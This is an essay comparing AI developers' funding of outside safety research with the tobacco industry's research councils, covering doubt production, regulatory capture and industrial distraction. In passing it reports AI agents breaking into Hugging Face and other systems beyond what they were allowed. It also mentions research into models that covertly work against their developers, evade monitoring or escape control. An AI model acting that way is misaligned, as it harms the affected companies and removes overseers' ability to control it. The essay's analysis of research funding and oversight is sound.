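# AI developers' funding of safety research and the lessons of the tobacco research councils

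## What the tobacco research councils were and what AI developers fund today

AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general AI models, pay for part of the outside research into the dangers of those models. They offer people who do not work for them stipends, grants, computing power and access to the models. A well-known precedent is the research body that American cigarette companies set up and used to fund university scientists from 1954 to 1998. The companies cited that science as proof that the harm of smoking was still an open question. Some of the work AI developers fund may be technically valuable, which makes it harder to draw lessons from the precedent.

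### The tobacco research councils

The medical case against smoking was already serious when the tobacco companies responded to it. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, trace it to a 1939 paper on smoking and lung cancer by the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, and to a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that confirmed the link. In 1954 the chief executives of the largest US tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They announced the committee in a newspaper advertisement that promised impartial research into tobacco and health.

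The committee had no laboratories. According to its entry in SNAC, an online catalogue of archival records, it distributed the member companies' money to outside scientists through grants-in-aid and some research contracts. In its first years it also did public relations work. By 1958 the companies had conceded that one organisation could not easily do both, and they created a separate body, the Tobacco Institute, for publicity. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in March 1964, according to the entry *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* in Tobacco Tactics, an online reference work on the industry. Here, "the tobacco research councils" means the body under both names.

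The tobacco industry disclosed that it had spent over $300 million on research through the councils in about forty years. That averages about $7.5 million a year, in dollars that for most of the period were worth several times what they are now. Tobacco Tactics notes that disclosing the spending helped the companies, because a large figure suggested that they were investing heavily in making tobacco safe.

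Funding varied widely around this average between years and places. The Minnesota Daily reported that fourteen University of Minnesota researchers received more than $2.67 million from the councils between 1956 and 1998, most of it in the 1990s. That total is less than one per cent of the $312 million in research grants that the whole university received in 1997 alone. The university did not need the councils' money to survive, so any influence they had there came about in another way. A grant could still matter a great deal to one laboratory.

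The council closed in 1998. The Master Settlement Agreement, which ended lawsuits by US states against the cigarette companies, required them to disband it, along with the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, another industry research programme. Tobacco companies continued to fund research. Philip Morris later ran its own grant programme, and Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 articles with at least some tobacco industry funding between 2008 and January 2022. China's state-owned tobacco company had sponsored 37 per cent of them and Philip Morris just under 9 per cent.

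### Why outside safety researchers need help

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can do serious harm and how to prevent it. People may misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks, or a system may behave in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes several lines of work in its programme for outsiders. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise systems more able than themselves. Those in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a model lead to a given answer. Others build "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault such as deceptiveness, to learn how the fault arises.

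Work of this kind is mostly experimental, and the experiments cost money. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that releases models for anyone to download, outlines one such experiment. The skills that help a defender find and repair a weakness in software can also help an attacker exploit it. A researcher would fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on defensive skills and then measure how much this helped each side. If defenders gained more, the researcher would still have to check that the gap was real, since an attacker might be able to recover offensive skills that the model only appeared to lack. Each step requires time on specialised processors, and the researcher must be able to alter the model.

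That last requirement concerns model access, which is the permission and technical means to use, examine or change a model. Most people who write software with a commercial model use an API, which lets them send text to the model on the developer's computers and get text back. Open-weight models allow more access because anyone can download and change the numbers that determine their behaviour. Developers' own staff have the most access.

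OpenAI has begun to give a few outsiders almost the same access as its staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let four organisations see its source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), as needed for each evaluation. One of the four, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. A researcher with only an API account might catch a model misbehaving, but could not search the training data for the cause or find out whether the company's monitoring systems had detected it.

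Tobacco scientists had no equivalent problem. A laboratory that wanted to study cigarettes without the companies' help could buy them in a shop.

AI developers also give researchers in-kind support, such as computing, model access, mentoring and office space, which can be worth almost as much as a salary. In its job description, Anthropic offered each fellow starting in May or July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month, and about $15,000 a month for computing.

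Philanthropists also pay for safety research, but their money is partly tied to the AI industry's fortunes. The nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. It runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of money depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

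### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, agentic oversight (the supervision of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and "high-severity misuse domains". OpenAI invited applicants from social science, cybersecurity and other fields as well as computer science, and put research ability above credentials.

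OpenAI said it would review all applications and notify successful candidates by 25 July. It did not state the funding amounts in its announcement, but Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), a Brazilian press report, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and computing worth up to $15,000 a month. Over the programme's nearly 21 weeks, each fellow would receive about $80,000 in stipend and perhaps $70,000 in computing. Exame adds that applicants had to be available full-time and that those who passed the first stage had technical tests and interviews with mentors.

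The mentors come from OpenAI, which did not name them in the announcement. Fellows can work remotely or alongside other fellows at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. By the end, each must produce substantial research, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They receive API credits and "other resources as appropriate", but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. A fellow who studies OpenAI's models therefore has roughly the same access as a paying customer, plus advice from a mentor at the company. The four organisations under the autumn agreements have far more access.

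OpenAI describes the research as independent, but its announcement contains no rule on who decides whether a fellow may publish an adverse finding (a result unwelcome to the body that paid for or enabled it).

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into, among other things, the closure of two of the company's internal safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI had started one of them, the superalignment team, in 2023 with a promise of 20 per cent of the company's computing over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024. The timing of the announcement is weak evidence about motive, since a ten-month programme with a host organisation takes more than a few hours to arrange. The Next Web's more substantial point is that the fellowship directs outsiders towards safety questions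 but does not restore the teams that OpenAI closed.

### Other programmes in late 2026

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) places the fellowship in a wider movement among large developers to pay for outside research through fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships. Anthropic's Fellows Program is older, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Constellation, which hosts OpenAI's fellows, also manages Anthropic's applications and interviews. A personal directory, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), repeats an estimate that Anthropic takes about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. The directory's 4 November edition also lists a new Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders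 to do research for between six weeks and six months.

Other support goes to institutions or to projects already under way. On 12 November OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The largest sum comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, which is more a supplier to AI developers than a developer itself. It will provide British researchers with computing worth $50 million a year for five years through cloud companies in the UK, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

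| Programme | Sum | Who selects | What recipients get | What recipients must deliver | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $3,850 a week; up to $15,000 a month of computing | OpenAI, after tests and mentor interviews | Stipend, computing, API credits, OpenAI mentors, workspace | A substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset | OpenAI; Exame |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week (May and July 2026 cohorts); about $15,000 a month of computing | Anthropic, with Constellation managing applications and interviews | Stipend, computing, Anthropic mentors, workspace | Four months on a project in line with Anthropic's priorities, with a public output as the aim | Anthropic |
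| Thinking Machines Lab safety research grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Thinking Machines Lab | Credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service | Safety research on open-weight models | Thinking Machines Lab |
| OpenAI support for a research network on AI and children | $2 million | Unconfirmed | Money for the network | Research over whose conclusions the teams keep control, including negative or inconclusive findings | EconoTimes |
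| OpenAI agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | No sum reported | OpenAI | Deep access to internal models, data and staff | Assessments of alignment and safeguards, with public reports to follow | ITPro |
| Nvidia computing for UK research | $50 million a year for five years, in computing | Unconfirmed; recipients include projects led from Oxford and UCL, and Imperial College London | Computing through UK cloud companies | Work on the safety and security of AI agents | The News International |

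Developers can also pay into pooled funds, in which several donors' money passes through one body that picks the projects.

AI developers' spending on safety research is closer in scale to the tobacco councils' than the wealth of the AI industry might suggest. If all of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows had been on the terms of mid-2026, their stipends and computing would have cost about $25 million in less than two years. This rough estimate is probably high, since earlier terms may have been less generous. It is more per year than the tobacco councils' average, but a dollar was worth more when the councils spent it. The two differ more in how they are organised than in how much they spend. The cigarette companies acted together through a single body that funded outside scientists. Most of the AI programmes belong to one company each, and in the two large fellowships the company's own researchers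 supervise the work.

### Capture, and the question about useful work

A field or body is captured when it comes to serve its funder's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen even when the results are true and the sponsor never tells scientists what to write. Lee Wattenberg, a professor of laboratory medicine and pathology at the University of Minnesota, received $176,920 from the Council for Tobacco Research between 1976 and 1979 for work on cancer and enzymes, and later sat on its Scientific Advisory Board for three years. He told the Minnesota Daily that the industry had never influenced his research and that nobody had pressed him to approve particular grants. He may well have been right, but the companies could still point to a programme full of such grants when they assured the public that scientists were looking into the matter.

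What would serve the funder is less obvious with AI developers, because their interests are mixed. A developer wants to sell its models, recruit good researchers and avoid rules that would slow it down. It also has its own reasons to want models that behave well. For example, ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Cigarette companies would gladly have sold a safe cigarette too, but ordinary use of their product caused the harm, so clear scientific evidence of that harm directly threatened sales.

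When a developer's interests coincide with the public's, the research it funds can serve both, and a method that exposes a deceptive model works no matter who paid for it. Research is harder to entrust to developers when those interests conflict, as with evidence that a profitable model is too dangerous to release or a study that points towards a legal limit on training. A field could produce many sound and useful papers and still have few people with the means or freedom to do that second kind of work. Reading the papers is therefore not enough to tell whether there is cause for concern, because that also depends on which studies nobody ran.

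## Doubt production: how the tobacco councils worked, and whether AI safety grants resemble them

Doubt production means paying for or publicising research to make an established harm look unsettled. The research can be accurate and the scientists honest, because the sponsor misleads people by how it describes the work. The tobacco research councils are the standard example. According to the European Environment Agency, other industries now draw on the tobacco companies' strategies to maintain doubt about harm and keep hazardous products on the market.

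### From the Frank Statement to the "open question"

In December 1953 the major American cigarette companies met to plan a joint answer to the growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They wrote that they put people's health above every other business consideration, that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes. They also pledged to fund research into tobacco and health, with a respected scientist in charge and a board of advisers who had no stake in the industry.

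The pledge made the denial more believable. Companies do not normally pay scientists to study a question that already has an answer, so a smoker who believed the promise of research had some reason to think the question was still open. John W. Hill, the public relations adviser behind the committee, understood this. According to Braun and colleagues, his strategy was to have the companies fund science to strengthen the sceptics and create controversy among researchers.

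The companies then had to keep the research going and keep mentioning it. They were still doing both in 1991, 27 years after the US Surgeon General published his report on the dangers of smoking. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra et al., 1991) reports that the companies publicly denied that anyone had proved smoking causes disease. They also claimed to want to clear up the smoking and health "question", and often pointed to their support for the Council for Tobacco Research as evidence that they did.

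This argument did not depend on what the studies found. Long after doctors were sure that smoking causes lung cancer, they still had much to learn about how it does so, such as which substances in smoke do the damage and why some heavy smokers never fall ill. The companies benefited when the public mistook these open questions for doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) quotes industry documents about funding research "into the gaps in knowledge in the smoking controversy". The funding was part of a strategy of creating doubt that the documents called "brilliantly conceived". Because each study that closes one gap tends to open another, a company can respond to every finding with a call for more research for decades.

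### What the court found

Much of what is known about the councils' purpose comes from a lawsuit. In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime and fraud, accusing them of misleading Americans for decades about the dangers of smoking. The federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and four other companies on 17 August 2006 in a 1,683-page opinion, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016). The ruling was civil, according to Tobacco Control Laws' database entry *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2006), and nobody went to prison.

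Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The Frank Statement's claim that authorities disagreed was therefore partly true when the companies made it. Kessler nevertheless found that they began a joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s, because their internal documents already recognised a link between smoking and disease. After 1964 their denials contradicted the scientific consensus as well as what they privately knew, and they continued to maintain until 1999 that nobody had proved smoking to be harmful.

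The councils' money reached scientists through two channels. In the first, researchers applied for grants and a Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the applications. Warner describes the board's members as independent scientists who also selected which grants to fund. The companies could point to this channel when asked whether the research was impartial.

The second channel consisted of "special projects", which the council also paid for but lawyers helped choose. The US Department of Justice (2003) said in its proposed findings that lawyers recommended projects, the cigarette companies approved them, and lawyers then administered the work. It made this claim about each of seven companies, including Philip Morris and its parent. The filing deserves caution because it is one party's case against another, but Kessler agreed on the main point. She treated the special projects as joint research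 that the companies' executives and lawyers directed, and discussed them alongside witness preparation and the lawyers' "special accounts".

Kessler was especially severe about the lawyers. She wrote, in a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes at length, that they told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted papers and reports to protect the companies' interests, and identified "friendly" scientific witnesses. The passage summarizes fifty years of conduct without singling out the council's grantees. It does not show that lawyers interfered with grants the scientific board had approved, and many of those grantees may never have dealt with a lawyer.

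The lawyers' projects and the board's grants served different purposes. A company facing a lawsuit needs particular evidence and people willing to present it to a jury. An independent board cannot promise either, but the lawyers' projects could supply both. The board's grants brought respectability, and because both kinds of project carried the council's name, research that the board had not chosen could seem more respectable too.

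In their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the government had failed to meet specific requirements of the racketeering law and that the remedies it wanted had no basis in the statute. Kessler accepted the charge of fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. An appeals court later upheld part of her decision, vacated part and sent part back to her. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal.

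The 1998 settlement with the states had already closed the council by the time of the ruling. Kessler's order covered the false statements about smoking and also barred US-based tobacco companies from re-creating the council in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, an analysis of two tobacco companies' presence at scientific events. Even a new council with a better scientific board would have breached the order.

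### Good science and grantees who disagreed with their sponsor

Much of the science that the council paid for was good. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, an article written while the council still existed, reports that the council boasted of having helped fund Baruj Benacerraf, a pathologist who won a Nobel prize for his work in immunology. He had other funders, so the council could claim only part of the credit. It is hard to see how his discoveries could have settled whether cigarettes cause cancer, so the council risked little by funding him and could associate itself with a famous scientist.

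The companies also sought out eminent scientists in other ways. In 1981 Philip Morris held a symposium in Richmond, Virginia, for researchers from government, universities and industry. Two Nobel laureates came. Rosalyn Yalow had developed the radioimmunoassay, a method of measuring tiny amounts of a substance in the blood, and Allan Cormack's work had led to the CT scanner. They endorsed nothing about cigarettes by attending, but a reader who would distrust a tobacco company's own laboratory has less reason to distrust a programme that such people are willing to join. Poor research would have served the companies much less well, because their critics could have exposed it.

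Most of the scientists the council funded thought the companies were wrong about the dangers of cigarettes. When Cummings and colleagues surveyed them, the vast majority believed that smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Time's news story on the survey, *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, reported that 93 per cent "strongly" believed that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer.

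That figure covers only the scientists who answered, and grantees who sided with the companies may have been less willing to reply. If more than about 54 per cent of the council's grantees took part, those who strongly held this belief were a majority of all grantees, even if all the non-respondents disagreed. The survey measured belief, so it cannot show whether the money affected what anyone chose to study.

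Time put the council's spending at $18 million a year, more than twice its average over four decades, without adjusting for inflation. In response to the survey, the industry said that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. This may well have been true of the grants that the scientific board chose, but it does not answer the criticism. A company that values a research programme mainly for its existence has little reason to care how each study turns out. Cummings and colleagues concluded that the industry would not accept even the opinions of scientists it had judged worthy of funding, and they asked scientists to consider the ethics of taking the money.

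The grantees' opinions did little to correct the companies' message, because few smokers heard them. A biochemist who thought cigarettes killed people could say so to colleagues, publish a sound paper on enzymes, and still be counted in the council's annual total of research. The scientific board was in a stronger position to object, because its members were independent and respected in their fields, and the companies relied on their names. Yet Warner points out that the board never publicly opposed the industry's position. He reports that knowledgeable observers saw the funding programme, and the board in particular, as a way to reinforce public doubt about the dangers of smoking.

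Scientists argued about this openly in the 1990s, as states sued the companies and Congress investigated them. Critics quoted in Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* accepted that researchers could keep their independence while taking tobacco money, but objected that the industry could still use them to support its claim that scientists doubted the hazards of smoking. Even a grantee who avoided bias through careful work could not control what the sponsor said about the programme. To prevent or counter this use of their work, scientists could refuse the grant or contradict the sponsor in public.

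### The conditions for doubt production

Four features of the tobacco case together made the council's grants a means of producing doubt. The harm was established, the sponsor denied it, the sponsor directed the research away from it, and the sponsor publicly cited the existence of the research as evidence that the question was open. Imagining the council without one of these features can show what that feature contributed.

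If smoking had been harmless, or if scientists had had no idea whether it was harmful, it would have been sensible to research the question and correct to call it open. A sponsor produces doubt if it has good evidence of the harm and hides it or speaks as if it had none. This can happen while scientists still dispute the harm, as Kessler's findings about the 1950s show.

If the companies had instead admitted in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer and kept funding the same immunology research, the grants would still have earned them goodwill and perhaps influence in universities. But the grants could not have made the harm look uncertain, because the companies themselves would have acknowledged it.

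The direction of the research matters for a different reason. A council that funded large comparisons of smokers and non-smokers would soon have produced evidence against its own sponsors. Grants for basic biology, or for other causes of lung disease, carried much less of that risk. This condition is the least strict of the four, since the companies could also have cited relevant studies until those studies were finished, though not comfortably for forty years.

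The last condition is that the funder publicizes the body it funds. If the tobacco companies had never mentioned the council to smokers, juries or Congress, its grants might still have distorted science, but the companies could not have used them to persuade the public that the science was unsettled.

A funding programme can produce doubt even if its science is good and its scientists are honest. The lawyers' special projects made the tobacco companies' conduct worse and gave them material for court, but the grants that independent scientists chose were enough to support the claim that inquiry was continuing. Excellent research, sincere grantees and a respected selection committee therefore cannot clear a programme of doubt production, because the evidence that matters is mostly about the sponsor.

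### AI safety grants compared with the councils

Some of the harms that funded AI safety researchers study are better established than others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no further study is needed to establish that. It is much less certain whether a future model could deceive its developer for months and escape its control. A developer can truthfully call that question open and fund research on it without exaggerating the uncertainty.

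The tobacco companies' conduct before 1964 suggests how an AI developer could still go wrong. A developer might find in its own tests that a model was dangerous, keep the results to itself, and tell lawmakers there was no good evidence either way. That statement would be deceptive even if outside scientists had not reached a consensus. A researcher with only a customer's access to the model would struggle to discover this. The four organisations under OpenAI's autumn agreements have a better chance, provided they are free to report what they see.

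On the second condition, AI safety grants differ sharply from tobacco funding, at least for the dangers that safety programmes cover. OpenAI's fellowship covers severe misuse, and Anthropic's covers deception by models. A company can hardly advertise for people to work on such problems without conceding that they exist. The cigarette companies never sponsored a fellowship on how their product killed people, and doing so would have made later lawsuits harder to defend.

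A developer may still speak freely about the dangers of systems that do not yet exist while denying that a product now on sale is harming its users. OpenAI's grant for research on AI and children concerns present-day users, so it is the one most worth comparing with the tobacco programme. The research teams reportedly control their own conclusions, which protects the science, but the tobacco council's grantees also kept their independence and the companies used them anyway. The grant would begin to resemble doubt production if OpenAI knew of a harm to children, denied it, and told legislators to wait for the research before acting.

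Most of the safety research described so far studies the danger directly. For example, the cyber-defence experiment that Thinking Machines Lab proposes could produce an unwelcome result about the kind of model the company releases. The closest equivalent in tobacco would have been a council grant to measure how many cancers a given brand caused. Developers still have a lot of influence over which dangers get studied, and they could use it to keep researchers away from the most awkward ones. That would shape the field's agenda, but it would be doubt production only if the developer also denied the neglected danger and cited the other research as a reason to doubt it.

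### Whether AI companies use uncertainty in policy debates

The remaining condition concerns what developers say in public. The most systematic evidence comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which searched news stories for signs that AI companies were bending regulation to their own interests. It started with a list of methods of influence, drawn partly from earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and refined it into 27 "mechanisms" in five groups. The mechanisms include lobbying, breaking existing laws, hiring former officials and sponsoring events.

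They then read 100 news stories in two batches. The first was a random sample of 25 from a collection of 100 that the team's experts had put together over months of discussion. For the second, they searched Google News for reports on AI policy from around the time of four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. From the 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters stories, for the agency's reliability, and narrowed the list by title to 683 articles and then to 181, from which they sampled 75. Two members of the team labelled each story separately, then discussed and settled their differences.

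They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the first batch and 170 in the second. Only 11 stories, all from Reuters, contained none. Efforts to shape knowledge or public debate were among the most common mechanisms, as were violations and disputed readings of the law. The team also found arguments accompanying these mechanisms in 49 of the 100 stories. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 stories. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12.

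These arguments differ from the tobacco companies' argument. The cigarette companies disputed that their product was dangerous. A lobbyist who tells a minister that a law will slow innovation or send business abroad is objecting to the law's economic effects, and can do so whether or not the product is dangerous. Birhane and colleagues did find two arguments that rely on uncertainty, but both were infrequent. One is that governments should wait for the technology to mature before they regulate it, and the other is that lawmakers do not understand it well enough to write good rules. The list of mechanisms also includes playing down or hiding the risks of AI, and using studies that lack scientific rigour. Those two are closer to the tobacco companies' conduct, but a company can do either without funding outside scientists.

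The counts call for caution. When the two readers first compared their labels, they agreed exactly on 21 stories, partly on 44, and had no mechanism in common on the other 35. They settled on final labels through discussion, but a different pair of readers might have chosen others. The choice of stories made an even larger difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the stories the experts collected and 3 per cent of those from Reuters, presumably because people who are worried about lobbying share articles about it. The definition is also broad, so a company that breaks a privacy law adds to the total whether or not it has influenced any regulator.

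Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers likewise says they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though the researcher sees the attempts as a hint of that loss. The study is best read as a catalogue of methods that journalists have reported. It does not establish how often companies use them or how well they work.

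Birhane and colleagues say little about safety grants. One of their 27 mechanisms is the funding of research and education, which is broad enough to include a safety fellowship, but their written findings include no such programme and no case in which a developer cited its grants as proof that a harm was in doubt. They say more about research funding in their review of earlier literature, where they count influence over AI safety work as a possible form of "academic capture" and state that industry funding deliberately shapes scientific conclusions in industry's favour. Most of the works they cite for that statement concern tobacco, medicine and chemicals. These works give reason to suspect that AI companies might act in the same way, but they are not evidence that the companies have done so.

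Another mechanism on the list, "ethics washing", may describe the risk from safety grants better. It means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without doing anything meaningful about either. A developer that cited its fellows as proof of its good character would be presenting itself this way, and could do so without denying any danger. The charge is harder to sustain when the fellows' work makes models safer, but a developer could still use a small programme to exaggerate its commitment to safety.

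News stories are also a poor place to look for doubt production. They record what companies do and say publicly, but the case against the tobacco companies depended on internal documents, brought out by whistleblowers and lawsuits, that showed the companies knew of the link they were denying. The lack of a comparable case in 100 articles about AI regulation is therefore only weak evidence that no developer has used its grants in this way. Stronger evidence would come from comparing a developer's internal test results with what it told the public and lawmakers at the time.

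## Industrial distraction: how accurate research can mislead

A company can mislead the public about a harm by funding and publicising accurate research on something else, without denying the harm or disputing any study. The philosophers O'Connor and Freeborn name this practice in *Industrial Distraction* (2025) and divide it into three forms. A distracting cause is something else that contributes to the same harm, to which the company draws attention. A distracting mitigation is a promised remedy that makes limits on the product seem unnecessary. A distracting effect is damage that a proposed policy would do, which the company emphasises so that people forget what the policy is for.

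None of these requires the company to claim that its product is safe. An AI developer that openly funds research into the dangers of its models is not denying those dangers, but it could still distract people.

### Exercise, asbestos and other real causes

By the time Coca-Cola began funding exercise research on a large scale, the evidence linking sugary drinks to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease was too strong for the company to deny outright. It paid for the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight, and publicised exercise research that it had not funded. O'Connor and Freeborn point out that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, did not accuse anyone of fraud or call the research inaccurate in its 2017 report on the campaign. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but the worry was that people who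 heard a great deal about exercise would blame inactivity for a problem that soft drinks had helped to cause.

The tobacco companies had done something similar decades earlier. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who regularly testified in court that patients' lung disease came from asbestos, not smoking. The industry also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as causes of lung disease. In 1986, as scientists were coming to agree that second-hand smoke was dangerous, a Tobacco Institute pamphlet listed other things that might make smokers' spouses ill, including allergens, pesticides, ozone and radon. The early marriage claim seems implausible, but asbestos and radon do cause lung cancer, so a journalist who checked those claims would have found good science behind them.

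### How a second cause weakens the case against the first

In their preprint *Industrial Distraction* (2024), Freeborn and O'Connor use probability theory to argue that distraction can work even on a perfectly logical reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.6 chance that sugary drinks lead to obesity and a 0.4 chance that inactivity does, and treats the two questions as unrelated. The reader then learns that obesity has risen. How far each belief should move depends on how likely a rise would be under each combination of causes. The table applies the preprint's assumed figures to 1,000 imagined cases.

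| Do drinks lead to obesity? | Does inactivity? | Cases in 1,000 | Chance that obesity rises | Cases in which it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 240 | 0.9 | 216 |
| Yes | No | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| No | Yes | 160 | 0.8 | 128 |
| No | No | 240 | 0.1 | 24 |

Obesity rises in 656 of the cases, and drinks are a cause in 504 of those. A reader who learns that obesity has risen should therefore raise their belief that drinks are a cause from 0.6 to about 0.77. If the reader then sees convincing research that inactivity leads to obesity, that leaves the 344 cases in which inactivity is a cause and obesity has risen. Drinks are also a cause in 216 of them, so the belief should drop to about 0.63.

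The reader has made no mistake, but has learned nothing in sugar's favour. Without inactivity as a cause, a rise in obesity was eight times as likely if drinks were a cause as if they were not (0.8 against 0.1). Once the reader accepts inactivity as a cause, a rise is almost as likely if drinks are not a cause (0.8) as if they are (0.9), so it is very weak evidence against drinks. The reader ends up barely more suspicious of them than before hearing about the rise. Specialists in probability call this "explaining away".

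O'Connor and Freeborn also work through a version in which the reader revises their estimate of how strongly each cause acts. At first the reader gives drinks a 0.8 chance of raising obesity on their own. After new evidence that inactivity is a powerful cause, that figure falls to 0.5. The fall is larger, but it depends on the reader keeping the overall chance of a rise in obesity fixed at about 0.84, so that a higher estimate for inactivity requires a lower one for drinks. A reader could also reasonably decide that a rise is more likely than they had thought. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no single answer without such assumptions.

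Explaining away also has limits. Their model assumes that the two causes are independent, which they say may not hold in reality, and the product must raise the risk by a smaller factor when the other cause is present. If smoking instead multiplied the risk of lung cancer by the same factor in asbestos workers as in everyone else, learning that a lung cancer patient had worked with asbestos would not make it any less likely that the patient had smoked. In that case, a jury would be wrong to treat the two as competing explanations, an error that testimony like Hueper's encouraged.

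### Whether accurate research can really mislead

Readers seem to gain from accurate research. They know more about exercise than they did, and the drop from 0.77 to 0.63 is exactly what the evidence warrants. O'Connor and Freeborn accept that people's beliefs about the distracting cause may improve, but object that the company supplies too much evidence about that cause and too little about its own product. They add that the company deliberately picks causes the public is not thinking about, in order to prevent effective policy, and that news coverage often overstates what the studies found.

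The reply about balance is the most convincing. In the worked example, the reader sees new research on inactivity and none on drinks. Suppose a study of drinks also existed, with a result four times as likely if drinks lead to obesity as if they do not. A reader who saw both studies would put the probability that drinks lead to obesity at about 0.87. The reader who stops at 0.63 has reasoned well from part of the evidence. Checking the inactivity research for errors would not reveal the study of drinks.

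The tobacco companies exploited the same weakness with research on smoking itself. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* reports that a research committee the companies funded sent pamphlets every two months in the 1950s to hundreds of thousands of journalists, doctors and policymakers. The pamphlets described studies that had found no link between tobacco and cancer. Many of those studies were sound and independent of the industry. Dozens of good studies have missed the link by chance, while hundreds have found it, and a doctor who saw only the pamphlets could not tell which group was larger.

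The reply about motive is weaker. A company's reasons for funding a sound study do not change what a reader should conclude from it. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that any good definition of "misleading" should be broad enough to include these cases, though they do not base their own use of the word on a formal theory. Motive matters for deciding whom to blame and helps in guessing what a company will leave out, but a lopsided body of research gives readers the same wrong impression even if nobody planned it.

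In AI safety, the overall balance of research matters more than any one developer's intentions. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the cause may be how the developer trained it, weak barriers around the test, or both. Research on better barriers is useful. But if developers funded a great deal of it while few outsiders had the access to study training, legislators could reasonably come to blame such break-ins mostly on weak barriers.

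### The dispute over sugar and heart disease

The effect of a sponsor's money is harder to identify when the scientists already agreed with the sponsor. Historians have argued about this in the case of the sugar industry, which had a direct link to the tobacco research councils. Sugar companies formed the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its own associate scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of the industry's part in a federal tooth-decay programme.

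In 2016 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that the foundation had paid Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The review, which played down sugar and emphasised fat, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. The same researchers write in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* that the foundation's funding was secret. Many people concluded that the sugar companies had misdirected nutrition science for decades.

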